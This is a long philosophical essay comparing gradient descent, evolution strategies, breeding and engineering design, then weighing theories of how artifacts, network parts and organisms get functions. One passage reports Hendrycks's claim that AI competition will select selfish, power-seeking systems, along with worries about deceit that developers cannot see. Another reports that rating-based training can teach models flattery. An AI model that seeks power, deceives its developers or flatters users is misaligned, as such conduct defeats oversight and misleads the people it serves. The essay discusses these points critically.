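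Gradient descent changes every parameter at each step, but it works out each change from the effect of altering that parameter slightly while the others stay as they are. It can therefore miss a pair of changes that help only when made together, which a designer could make. If a machine's output is x times y, the right output is 1, and both parameters start at 0, raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Both slopes are zero, so gradient descent does nothing, although setting both parameters to 1 would remove the error. If both start at 0.1, raising either one helps a little, so gradient descent raises both. This is one reason engineers start networks from random values instead of zeros.

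In a true valley, the slope leads back to where the system started. A step that is too long may jump across the valley, and so may a step based on a small, unrepresentative batch of examples. Chance plays a similar role in the evolution of small populations.

All three processes can therefore pass through a worse state on the way to a better one, though some do so more often than others. Their reasons for doing so differ in kind. The first mutation would have had the same early history even if the second had been impossible, because the pair's benefit had no effect until both mutations were present. The camera maker, by contrast, would have left the old lens in place without a longer box available.

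### Getting a slope from random mutations

The contrast between random mutation and directed adjustment looks just as sharp, but here the mathematics brings natural selection and gradient descent closer together.

A machine with a single parameter θ has a score f(θ), where higher is better. Its mutants have parameters θ + σε, where ε is a random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the mutations. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that if we multiply each mutant's score by ε/σ and average over many mutants, the result is the slope of a slightly blurred version of f. As the mutations get smaller, this result approaches the slope, or gradient, of f itself.

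A simple case confirms this. Let f(θ) = −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. At θ = 1 the slope is −2(1 − 3) = 4. A mutant's score is

−(−2 + σε)² = −4 + 4σε − σ²ε²,

and multiplying by ε/σ gives

−4ε/σ + 4ε² − σε³.

Positive and negative values of ε are equally likely, so the first and last terms average to zero. The average of ε² is 1, which leaves 4. Mutants on the better side had higher scores, so the weighting tilted the average towards them without anyone having to calculate a slope.

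Engineers call methods that change a system by such averages evolution strategies. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove a more general result for a procedure closer to natural selection, because it keeps some mutations and discards others. The procedure changes all the parameters of one network by small random amounts. It always keeps the change if the error falls. If the error rises by an amount D, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βD), where a larger β makes the rule stricter. For very small mutations, the average change in each parameter per step is

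−(βσ²/2) × (slope of the error with respect to that parameter).

This is the rule for gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. The proposed changes are equally likely to point in any direction, but the procedure rejects more of those that increase the error, especially where the slope is steeper. If it keeps only changes that do not increase the error, the average step still goes down the slope, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

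Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on a network with 90 parameters that learned to reproduce a wave. Individual runs of mutation strayed to either side of gradient descent's path, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. A larger network with 7,489 parameters gave a similar result.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, accepts the mathematics but objects that the rule for keeping harmful mutations comes from physics, where β is inversely proportional to temperature. Biologists have no reason to treat random changes in a population as heat. Grimmer points out that population genetics has a gradient rule of its own, which Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

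change in the average trait = (heritable variation) × (slope of the logarithm of mean fitness).

Variation plays the role of the step size in gradient descent. If beetles vary a great deal in shade and hardly at all in size, equal selection pressures on both will change their shade much more. Grimmer proves that, for organisms that reproduce asexually, many standard training methods become faithful simulations of evolution once the right kind of random drift is added. Adam, a popular method, needs a small modification first.

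So random variation is compatible with directed change. Mutation followed by selection gets information about the slope from trials, while gradient descent gets it from a calculation. Neither uses information about distant, untried arrangements, whereas the camera maker does when she works out where the plate must go. The three processes differ in degree in this respect, and gradient descent is closer to natural selection than the word "directed" suggests.

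### Noise, cost and inheritance

The correspondence is with the average over many runs, whereas the history of life is a single run. When Whitelam and colleagues used a looser rule that kept more harmful mutations, single runs looked little like gradient descent, though their average still followed it. The correspondence also requires small mutations. With larger ones, a network may still learn, but by a different path, and with very large ones it does not learn in any reasonable time.

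Estimating a slope by trial also takes many trials. In the example with the slope of 4, if σ is 0.1, the value from a single mutant typically misses 4 by about 40. It takes about 10,000 mutants to bring the typical error of the average down to 0.4, whereas calculus gives the exact answer at once. Salimans and colleagues score mutants in opposite pairs, which reduces the scatter considerably. Their method still needed three to ten times as much data to match an established form of reinforcement learning on most of a set of Atari video games, though it used about two thirds less computation.

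Searching by trial works even when there is no slope to calculate. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) notes that the score can even jump from one value to another. Nobody could write an animal's chance of survival as a smooth formula in its genes, but animals with different genes still survive at different rates. Engineers long assumed that such methods would not work for very large networks. But in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used one to adjust all the parameters of language models that had billions of parameters, and it outperformed reinforcement learning in several respects, including the stability of training.

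Averaging over mutants also differs from letting only the best ones survive. If the earlier machine, whose score is −(θ − 3)², has reached θ = 2.9, it scores −0.01. A mutant with θ = 3.9 scores −0.81, and one with θ = 1.9 scores −1.21. Both are worse than the parent, so if only the fittest survived, nothing would change. But half the difference between the mutants' scores is 0.2, which is exactly the slope at 2.9, and a small step toward the better mutant improves the parent.

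Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found this happening in large models. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on small Sudoku puzzles, making thirty mutants at each step. Partway through training, practically every mutant was worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving. The mutants were all almost the same distance from the parent and their scores had dropped by similar amounts, so the remaining differences between their scores indicated which directions were better. Averaging preserved this information and cancelled much of the rest. The researchers also tried taking a short step towards the best mutant alone, which is closer to selection, and the model improved less than it did with averaging.

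None of the thirty mutants left descendants. Each affected the next version of the model only through a number that went into an average. A green beetle, by contrast, is green because it inherited the colour from beetles that survived. A population can also evolve in two directions at once, as when some beetles settle on leaves and others on bark, whereas a single network has only one set of parameters at a time.

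Whether a process changes a population or a single system matters less than one might expect for where the search goes, since Whitelam and colleagues needed only one network. It matters more for what the result inherits, because copying a successful item is different in kind from adjusting an item that persists, even when both lead to the same numbers.

### Breeders, antennas and trial and error

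Breeding combines features of natural selection and design. Darwin discussed it early in *On the Origin of Species*, and *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich) explains that he used it to lead readers gradually towards natural selection. In what he called methodical selection, a breeder chooses parents to produce a trait she has in mind. In unconscious selection, people favour certain animals without meaning to change the breed. For example, someone may keep the puppies of her best sheepdogs because she wants good dogs next year. After many generations of this, the breed may be quite different.

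Both kinds of breeder work on a population and depend on mutations that occur without regard to what the breeder wants. But the methodical breeder can accept a loss now for a later gain. She may keep a hen that lays badly for its rare plumage, planning to cross its chicks with better layers. Selection can therefore involve foresight even when the variation it acts on does not.

In an example from engineering, the three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas that would fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide and send strong signals over a broad range of angles. Linden, Hornby and colleagues chose a general type, a wire antenna with four identical arms, and let a computer program vary the shape of an arm. Each candidate was a list of instructions to add a certain length of wire or turn through a certain angle. The program simulated each candidate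 and gave it a score that combined how well it matched the radio equipment with how far its signal fell short at the angles that mattered. Better candidates contributed more to the next generation. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the team used two such programs, with different ways of describing an antenna and different scores, and built the best antenna from each.

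NASA changed the satellites' orbit while these antennas were being tested, so the antennas now had to work straight overhead as well. The symmetry of four arms made that impossible. The engineers switched to a single arm without branches, because branching wires had been hard to make accurately. They also revised the score, and had a new antenna within a month. It flew in March 2006 and was the first computer-evolved hardware in space. On a model of the satellite, a pair of the evolved antennas was 93 per cent efficient, against 38 per cent for a pair that a contractor had designed conventionally. The evolved antenna took about three person-months of work, compared with about five for the conventional one.

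The engineers knew what signal they wanted but not what shape would produce it, and the bends in the wire look nothing like a conventional design. But they had ruled out most shapes before the search began, and they ruled out more when the orbit changed. A program that varied the wires of the four-armed antenna could never have produced the one-armed design that was needed.

Linden and colleagues describe the method as automating "cut-and-try engineering", which means making something, testing it and altering it. Engineers search intelligently but cover far fewer designs than the method does. Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, thinks ordinary design also has much in common with breeding. A designer tries to produce something with certain properties, but materials and circumstances limit the result, just as a rabbit breeder cannot fully control how the next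 litter turns out. Once the product is on sale, whether anyone makes more of it depends on buyers, regulators and chance.

In Brey's account, designers have the most foresight when creating variants and the least control over which ones survive. The satellite antenna was nearly the reverse, because the program altered the wires without foresight while the engineers specified in advance what would count as success at each angle.

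Brey suggests that the right explanation depends on the question. A pan may have a curved handle because its designer wanted it to be easy to grip. An evolutionary explanation may serve better if we ask why a technology changed over many years, because the answer may need to include buyers' choices as well as designers' intentions.

### Whether natural selection must be blind

Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. A breeder's flock meets all three, and the simulated antennas more or less did too. Excluding such cases from natural selection requires a further condition, and a proposal discussed in *Biology and Philosophy* in 2024 would add "no teleology".

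Brey considers a similar principle, which he calls blindness, that variation and selection do not depend on foresight or learning and do not result from any goals. He thinks this is too strong even for wild animals, which choose their mates, prey and habitats, often with some expectation of what will happen. Their choices affect which traits spread. Brey raises the objection that wild rabbits do not mate to produce white-furred offspring, whereas a breeder may pair rabbits for that purpose. He grants the difference but sees no reason to describe the two processes in different terms.

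One could meet the objection with a narrower condition, that selection is natural only if nobody selects for the sake of what later generations will be like. This rules out the methodical breeder but not the rabbits. It is unclear whether it rules out the owner of the sheepdogs, who wants good puppies but has no plans for the breed. The condition also separates cases that hardly differ. If bacteria meet the same dose of streptomycin on a microbiologist's plate and in the soil, and the same thing happens to the cells, it would be odd to say that natural selection occurred only in the soil.

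Boudry and Friederich treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree, with some processes being clear examples and others marginal. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which compares processes along several dimensions, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own features. The most important dimension for them is how far intelligent agents direct the process, either by proposing variants or by choosing among them. Boudry and Friederich think the choosing matters more.

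Boudry and Friederich are responding to an argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. He holds that companies competing to build AI systems will create the conditions for natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures that seek power. Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions don't determine which traits will succeed. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but people have bred many of them to be gentle, and an aggressive dog often leaves no puppies. AI development is more like dog breeding than life in the wild, because people decide which systems to copy, release or abandon. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign whole systems, so the lines of descent are much more tangled than those of animals. Boudry and Friederich would share Hendrycks's worry if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for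 resources.

They point out that domesticated does not mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies may want lethal machines. They also discuss the objection that engineers do not understand the inner workings of trained networks, so their selection might be blind after all. They reply that breeders knew nothing of DNA and still controlled which animals reproduced.

This answer is right about who does the selecting, but it gives less reassurance about the results. A breeder can select only for what she can observe, and a trained system may score well by responding to something else that happened to accompany success. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, but this will work only to the extent that developers can see those signs. The comparison with domestication also fits the choice among finished systems better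 than it fits training. A company that builds on one model and drops another acts somewhat like a breeder, but breeding has no close counterpart to gradient descent, which adjusts a single network millions of times.

Most of these cases are better understood as matters of degree than by a single condition, but two differences in kind remain. One is whether anyone has the outcome in mind. A population doesn't, and no series of small improvements in its "foresight" would change that. People can have more or less of an outcome in mind. The owner of the sheepdogs thinks of good dogs but not of a breed, and the antenna engineers thought of a signal but not of a shape.

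The other difference is that engineers choose the measure of success for a network and can change it later, as NASA's engineers did when the orbit changed, whereas nobody chose survival and reproduction as the measure for beetles. What it takes to survive also shifts as organisms alter their surroundings, which is partly why Hamidi and Deacon resist talk of a search with an end point. People's control over a measure they have set is again a matter of degree, since a product designer has less control over the market than a microbiologist has over a culture plate.

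A "no teleology" condition would be more useful if it applied to particular features instead of whole processes. The satellite antenna sends a strong signal at low angles because the engineers wanted it to, but no engineer intended a given bend in its wire. The bend is there because antennas with similar bends scored well.

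## What an artifact is for, and whether the parts of a trained network have functions

Whether an unplanned bend in the antenna's wire has a function depends on how artifacts get their functions. Philosophers disagree about how even can openers and chairs get theirs, and the disagreement matters more for machines whose parts nobody planned.

### Makers, users and copies

The most obvious answer is that a tool is for whatever its maker meant it to do. Karen Neander holds a view of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*. On this view, a tool has a function as soon as a designer chooses it in the belief or hope that it will have some effect, whereas a bird's wings needed a long history of selection first. Users can give objects functions too. Someone who knocks in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel the function of hammering, at least for the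 moment.

Others think that how people use a thing matters more than what its maker intended. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which treats laws as artifacts, takes up Ehrenberg's distinction between design function and use function. It argues that use ultimately determines an object's function, since a new use can in time become what the object is properly for. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas give both makers and users a role. On their theory, a designer works out a plan for using the object, has good reason to think it will work, and passes it on to users, who pass it on to one another.

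Another view resembles the selected-effect theory of organs. Crawford Elder compares floor lamps with cats' whiskers. Cats inherit whiskers because whiskers helped earlier cats get around in the dark, and people keep making floor lamps because earlier lamps helped people do the same. Beth Preston also bases proper functions on a history of copying, but adds system functions, which are contributions to a larger arrangement. The proper function of a plate is to hold food, but its system functions may include catching water under a potted plant or, in a heavy enough stack, pressing moisture out of tofu. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) gives the example of a spam filter's role within an email system.

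Preston denies that intentions come before functions. People intend to make plates because they live among plates, and they can think of putting a plate under a potted plant only where there are both plates and potted plants.

In most cases all these views agree. People design chairs for sitting, sit on them, and go on making them because earlier chairs were good to sit on. But suppose an inventor builds a can opener on a new principle, and it doesn't open any cans. If the maker's intention is enough, the device is for opening cans and fails to do so, which is what most people would say. If functions come from users, it has none yet. On Houkes and Vermaas's account, it can have one if the inventor had good reason to expect success, though presumably not if it was a perpetual motion machine. The copying view has the most trouble, because the device has no ancestors. It has no system function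 either, because it does nothing. On Ruth Millikan's theory, it can derive a function from the inventor's intention, as Henshall's corkscrew did, but Preston omits this part of Millikan's theory.

The opposite difficulty arises when somebody pushes a chair against a door to hold it open. If the chair slides and the door swings shut, nobody would call it a defective chair. On the copying view, this is because people copied earlier chairs because they could sit on them, so holding doors is at most a system function of this one. Accounts on which any user's intention creates a function have to explain why the chair's failure to hold the door is not a malfunction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among their main problems. On a view based on established use, the chair might become a doorstop if a café used it as one for twenty years and nobody sat on it.

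So intentions explain the function of the prototype better than copying does, but the reverse is true for the chair. This is a reason to prefer a mixed theory such as Millikan's, at least for whole artifacts.

### A vending machine in Panama

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When a quarter goes in, the coin tester enters a physical state, which Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal slugs also put the tester into Q. Accepting a slug is a mistake only because the people who designed, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters. The physics alone doesn't make it a mistake, since the right sort of slug produces Q as reliably as a quarter does.

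Somebody then moves the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same metal stock as U.S. quarters, and ordinary vending machines could not distinguish the two. A quarter-balboa therefore puts the tester into the same state that a U.S. quarter did. But in Panama the quarter-balboa is the right coin, and a U.S. quarter counts as a slug.

If only the original maker's intention matters, the machine is still a detector of U.S. quarters and makes a mistake whenever it accepts a quarter-balboa. On the copying view, it is also a detector of U.S. quarters, because the factory kept making this model for that purpose. Its use in Panama is then like the chair's use as a doorstop. If use matters, the machine is now a detector of quarter-balboas.

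Dennett asks about the first coin the machine accepts in Panama. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise there chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, then detecting them is already its function and the first acceptance is correct, even if a counter on the machine still shows its ten years of American service. If the machine arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, but later ones can be correct once somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work. Dennett says he agrees with Millikan here and describes the machine as literally selected. But the franchise holder selects one existing machine and copies nothing, so the case is closer to a user's intention than to the history of floor lamps.

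Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. An encyclopedia has it only because people wrote it and read it for their own purposes, so its intentionality is called derived. The same would seem to be true of a computer that answered questions from the encyclopedia's text. Many philosophers think that human thoughts have original intentionality, which does not come from anyone else's purposes. When Dennett brought up the vending machine in a discussion with Jerry Fodor, Fodor immediately replied that it was irrelevant, because artifacts have only derived intentionality.

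Dennett thinks that human beings, too, have only derived intentionality. He imagines a person who builds a robot to carry and protect the capsule in which she will sleep until 2401. She can't steer the robot while she sleeps, so it has to find energy, avoid danger, form alliances with other robots and make its own plans. It might even take up a project that harms her. If artifacts have only derived intentionality, then so does this robot, however clever its plans. On Richard Dawkins's view of evolution, people are also survival machines, built by natural selection in a way that preserves genes. Dennett concludes that our thoughts get their meaning in the same way as the robot's states. On this view, a thinker has no special authority about what her own thoughts mean. And if two interpretations of a state's function are equally well supported, there is no deeper fact about which is right.

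Dennett sees that this is awkward, since genes have no thoughts from which ours could get their meaning. His answer relies on free-floating rationales, which are the reasons for a design, though nobody had those reasons in mind. But "derived" then covers two different relations. The tester's state is about quarter-balboas because the franchise holder thinks about quarter-balboas. A person's thought about horses may owe its content to a history of selection, but nobody in that history did the thinking for her, so a defender of original intentionality can call her thought original. The move to Panama is a convincing example of a state whose meaning changes while everything inside the machine stays the same, but to conclude that all meaning is derived, Dennett has to treat natural selection as if it were another owner.

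Fred Dretske took a position in between. He thought that engineers could make an artifact that acquired original intentionality by learning, but not one that had it when first switched on. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period in which a state gets its meaning and the period in which it can be wrong, and he questioned whether anything marks that line. Nothing does in animals, but in many trained networks the end of training does, because engineers stop adjusting the parameters before they release the system. Fodor's objection is therefore weaker for networks than for animals, although engineers may resume the training later.

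### Parts that nobody planned

Engineers designed the vending machine's coin tester to test coins, which is why people say that it is for testing coins. Engineers also know what they want from a trained network as a whole, but they usually have no beliefs about what a given part does. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* reports that *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (Hurshman, 2024) argues that the components of such networks therefore have no functions that come from intentions. An engineer cannot intend a part to do something if she has no idea how the parts work.

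The parts of a trained network can still do recognisable jobs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) discusses an experiment with Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Researchers trained a network only on written lists of moves, and it learned to continue the lists with legal moves. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to guess whether each square was black, white or blank, using only the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a list. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

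A powerful enough probe might have computed the position from some trace of the moves. So the researchers also changed the activations as if a disc had a different colour. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which means the network itself was using the activations to keep track of the position.

This shows what the activations do, but not that doing it is their function. Hearts make a thumping sound, for example, but that is not their function. Whether the activations have the function of representing the board depends on what gives them a function, if anything does.

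### Training as a source of functions

Goldstein and Levinstein think that training can do this. They see it as a kind of artificial selection, in which arrangements of parameters that reduce the error tend to persist, much as traits that help an organism do. An arrangement's function depends on how it helped to reduce the error. They admit that training differs crucially from natural selection, since mutations are random while training adjusts parameters in the direction of lower error, but they argue that this does not matter to a theory of function, because in both cases there is a clear difference between normal and abnormal performance.

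They are probably right about randomness. Mutation and selection can, on average, follow the same slope as gradient descent, and the selected-effect theory doesn't require useful variations to arise by chance. It is less clear what selection acts on in training, because training changes parameters without copying them.

Activations are more promising. A pattern of activation lasts only a moment, but the network produces another of the same type whenever it receives a similar input. If earlier patterns of that type reduced the error, the adjustments that followed will have tended to preserve the network's ability to produce them. The Othello network's record of a square is then rather like the rat's habit of pressing the lever. Calculating the slope also partly distinguishes patterns that help reduce the error from those that merely accompany them. If changing a pattern would not affect the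 output, the slope will not lead training to preserve it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use a similar idea to explain how a language model's inner states could be about the world when the model was trained only on text. They require that a state carry information about the thing it represents and have a suitable history of selection or learning. They think text can supply the information because people who live in the world wrote it. Similarly, most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but they can still think about it.

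Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next word or piece of a word, from its ultimate functions, which are the broader tasks it performs by predicting. A prediction succeeds if it matches what comes next in the text, whether or not the text is true. But companies usually train a chatbot further on human ratings. People rank several answers to the same question by standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to score well with the second model. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the chatbot the ultimate function of producing true statements. It can then misrepresent the world, because a false statement fails at something the chatbot is supposed to do.

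They think, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in a case like Othello, since keeping track of the board is such a good way to predict legal moves. On their view, pictures and robot bodies do not help by themselves. A system that only learns to match photographs with captions does not have the function of representing the world accurately. A language model that breaks instructions into steps for a robot gains nothing from the robot's body if the robot's successes and failures never alter the model.

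In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that training does connect perception, action and success in some newer robots, so some inner states persist because they help the robot choose actions. They also acknowledge that theories developed for animals may not be the best ones for networks, and that a network's states may not correspond to any human concept.

### Functions from present use

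*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference, bases functions on what people do with a system now. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A part has a deployment function if it contributes to what the whole system is for, even if the engineers have no beliefs about the part. The part's function is whatever it does that contributes.

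*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* gives the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. According to the paper, the minerals therefore had the function of forming the plates. In the same way, the purpose people have for a whole network could give functions to parts that nobody understands.

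This is a good reply to Hurshman if the Roman minerals had a function, but a defender of copying can agree that they did. If Roman builders repeated a recipe because earlier piers had lasted, the minerals are part of the reason they made more concrete of that kind. The accounts differ only on the first durable pier, whose minerals had a deployment function but no history of success yet.

The definition may also count too many things as functions. Suppose the lock on a shed rusts, and the rust jams it so firmly that a thief gives up. The definition implies that the rust is for jamming the lock, because this helps the lock keep thieves out, which is what the owner uses it for. Yet the jamming seems to be a lucky accident. A theory of selected effects doesn't give the rust a function unless the owner keeps or copies the lock because of the rust. A defender of deployment functions could accept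 that the rust has a function, or point out that the Roman minerals were a lucky accident too.

Malfunction raises another difficulty. Robert Cummins, who also defines a part's function as its contribution to a larger system, gave up the idea that a part could malfunction. The conference paper keeps the idea on the grounds that people set a real standard for the whole system, so a part falls short when it fails to make its characteristic contribution. That seems right for a part that usually contributes but occasionally fails, but a part that never contributed anything has no characteristic contribution to make. So the account needs at least some facts about how the part normally works, but none about how training produced it.

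The paper's best argument is that people who study the insides of networks mostly want to predict and correct failures, so they need to know what a part contributes to what the system does now, which may differ from the role it had in training. An accidental duplicate of the Othello network would serve them as well as the original, just as Swampman's heart would serve a physiologist as well as an ordinary heart.

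### A false answer about tax

A company trains a language model to predict text, then adjusts it to earn good ratings from people, and an accounting firm uses it to answer tax questions. Suppose the law does not let employees deduct the cost of ordinary office clothes. A customer asks whether she can deduct a new suit, and the model replies fluently and confidently that she can.

Judged by intentions, the system as a whole has failed, because the company wanted true answers and the firm wanted correct tax advice. If Hurshman is right that intentions gave the parts no functions, then none of the parts has failed by that standard. Judged by customers' use, the whole system has also failed, once people have come to rely on its advice. But the same answer would suit a novelist who uses the model to write speeches for a character who is an incompetent accountant.

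On the copying view, whether the false answer is a malfunction depends on why the company kept its earlier models and built others like them. It is a malfunction if the company did so because those models answered correctly. But if customers paid for them mainly because they wrote well and sounded confident, a fluent false answer still fulfills the model's function.

The training in prediction also selected for producing likely text, which can be false. If many web pages wrongly say that people can deduct suits, an answer that repeats the error is the text one would expect, and the parts that predict text have performed their function. Goldstein and Levinstein could still find a malfunction among the inner states, because they argue that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text about it. If the network has a state whose function is to track the rule about clothes, and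 that state has the rule wrong, it misrepresents the law even when the answer is the expected text.

For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the ratings make the clearest difference. If raters rewarded truthful answers, the false one fails at an ultimate function. This would be so even if the model were often wrong about tax, just as a prey animal's predator detector, they point out, may give mostly false alarms. But Goldstein and Levinstein describe the same stage of training as teaching models to tell people what they want to hear. The training procedure receives only the ratings, just as the procedure in CoinRun received only a reward. If raters looked up the law before ranking the answers, training selected at least partly for truth. If they went by tone, training selected for the confident answer about the suit, and calling it a malfunction would require some other standard.

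Deployment functions provide a standard that does not depend on the raters. The firm uses the system to give correct answers about tax, so the wrong answer about the suit is a failure whatever the raters rewarded. If some part of the system normally carries information about which expenses people can deduct, and it is wrong about the suit, that part has malfunctioned and misrepresents the law. But there may be no such part, in which case the system fails its customer although nothing in it is broken, as a watch with no date display fails someone who wants to know the date.

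The accounts based on training and on present use differ most if the answer used to be true. Suppose the legislature ended the tax deduction for suits last month, after the network had been trained. On the selected-effect theory, the part that encodes the old rule may be working properly in conditions unlike those it was trained in, like a healthy eye in total darkness. By the standard of deployment, it is failing, because customers ask about current law. An engineer repairing the service will probably find the deployment standard more useful, but she will have to look at the training to explain why the part encodes the old rule.

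## Whether only self-maintaining things have ends of their own

The answer about the suit might count as a failure only by standards that came from people, whether the raters, the company, the firm or its customers. A diseased tree that drops its leaves in June seems to be failing at something even if nobody wants the tree. Some philosophers explain this by saying that a tree has ends of its own, while a machine has only the ends people give it. On their view, the way a thing is organised matters much more than whether selection or design produced it.

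### The watch and the tree

The contrast goes back to sections 64 and 65 of the *Critique of Judgment*. Kant observes that one wheel in a watch moves another, so each is there for the sake of the rest. But no wheel produces another, since the watchmaker made them all. A watch also does not make other watches, replace its lost parts or repair itself.

A tree produces and maintains itself to some extent. It produces other trees of its kind, and it grows by turning what it absorbs into its own material. Its parts also keep one another alive. For example, the tree produces its leaves, but the leaves sustain the tree, and stripping them off repeatedly kills it. Kant concludes that in an organism every part is both an end and a means. In his view, a machine has only the power to move, whereas an organism can also form itself.

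Philosophers now call a watch's end extrinsic because a maker or user sets it. An intrinsic end comes from a thing's own organisation. Kant did not claim to know that trees have intrinsic ends, since he tied every end to a concept. Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, find two groups among his successors. One uses purposes only as a guide to discovering mechanisms. The other, which began with Schelling and Hegel, holds that organisms really are purposive because they organise themselves. Gambarotto and Nahas think this bolder view deserves more attention. Its best-developed modern form is the organisational approach. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, defenders of this approach often cite Kant as a precursor but want to make purpose a respectable part of natural science.

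### Staying in existence as a standard

A cup of hot coffee cools to room temperature. It is then at equilibrium and needs nothing more to stay there. A living body can exist only far from equilibrium, with energy and matter flowing through it. Its parts constantly decay, so it has to keep rebuilding the ones that keep it alive.

*Life as Plasmas* (2026) summarises an account of this rebuilding that the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman gave in 2000. Energy does work only if something, called a constraint, channels it, as an engine's cylinder makes hot gas push a piston instead of spreading in every direction. An engine's work does not make new cylinders, but some of the work in a cell rebuilds the constraints that made the work possible. A system has closure when its constraints depend on one another for their existence.

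Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, build a theory of function on this idea. A cell's membrane keeps the substances inside it at the right concentrations, and its DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement. The cell makes both, and would not last without them. In general, a part has a function in a system if and only if:

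1. the part helps to maintain the organisation of the system,
2. that organisation produces and maintains the part, and
3. the system produces distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen meets the first but not the second, because the body does not make it. Oxygen is therefore useful to the body but has no function in it.

This theory offers a new answer to Kant's problem of how circulation could explain the presence of a heart, when the heart has to exist before blood can circulate. A hawk's heart is still there this morning partly because it kept the hawk alive last night. The heart's earlier effect helps to explain its presence now, with no appeal to ancestors or to a concept of a heart. But this answers only half of the problem, because it explains how the heart lasts and not how it first formed.

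The theory also has a standard of success. A self-maintaining system must behave in certain ways to continue existing, and Mossio and colleagues treat these conditions, which no observer chose, as the norms for what it does. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, objects to a similar theory by the philosopher Peter McLaughlin on the grounds that it rests on the value judgement that persistence is the only good for a living thing. The objection has some force against Mossio and colleagues too. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, and it would be odd to call this a failure. Facts about what a system needs in order to last do not show that it ought to last without a further argument.

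Malfunction is harder to explain on the organisational theory than on the selected-effect theory. A person who goes blind can find other ways of getting about, so the eyes have a function without being indispensable. Mossio and colleagues say that a part malfunctions when it fails to contribute what such parts contribute to a certain way of living, within a certain class of systems. A blind hawk's eyes are therefore defective only by comparison with how other hawks live. Barandiaran objects that the most influential organisational theory of malfunction leaves out standard cases, and proposes another based on the conditions a system needs to stay viable.

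On this account, accidental benefits can also count as functions. If glasses help someone to stay alive, holding them up becomes what Mossio and colleagues call a secondary function of the nose, after its primary function of warming and moistening air. Most theories of function are designed to exclude this example.

### The first green beetle and the mule

The organisational and selected-effect theories usually assign the same functions, because what keeps an animal alive now is mostly what kept its ancestors alive. They differ over the first green beetle to appear among brown ones. Its colour has no function yet on the selected-effect theory, but on the organisational theory it has one as soon as it helps keep the beetle alive. Mossio and colleagues count this in favour of the organisational theory, because they think a part's function should be informative about what the part does now,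 and not only about its past.

They are right that a physiologist would want this. But the two theories explain different things. The first green beetle is alive today partly because its colour hid it yesterday. That explains why there is still a green beetle, but a mutation explains why it is green rather than brown. Once green beetles have displaced brown ones, but not before, we can say that beetles are green rather than brown because green hides them.

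Mules, the offspring of a horse and a donkey, are nearly always sterile. A mule's heart has a function on both the selected-effect and organisational theories, since it descends from hearts that spread because they pumped, and it keeps the mule alive. A female mule's ovaries descend from ovaries that produced young, so on the selected-effect theory that is their function, and they fail at it. On the organisational theory, producing young is not their function, because it would do nothing to keep the mule alive. The organisational theory implies the same about a fertile mare's ovaries, which is a bigger problem for it, since hardly any biologist would deny that they are for reproduction.

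Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive organs have no function for the individual, but suggest that they have one in a larger self-maintaining system, such as a line of descent, which individuals keep going and which in turn produces them. They admit that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) returns to the problem. But a mule does not keep either parent's line going. Holt raises a related difficulty about cells that destroy themselves, as many do in a healthy body. To cover such cases, she proposes that a trait may work for the good of a larger system, or of other systems of the same type, as well as for its bearer's own maintenance.

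The selected-effect theory therefore gives a simpler account of what a mule's ovaries are for. But a mule heals its wounds and looks for water, and it is hard to believe that having no foals gives it fewer ends of its own than a horse. An animal's organisation seems a better guide than its place in a line of descent to whether the whole animal has ends.

### Candles and storms

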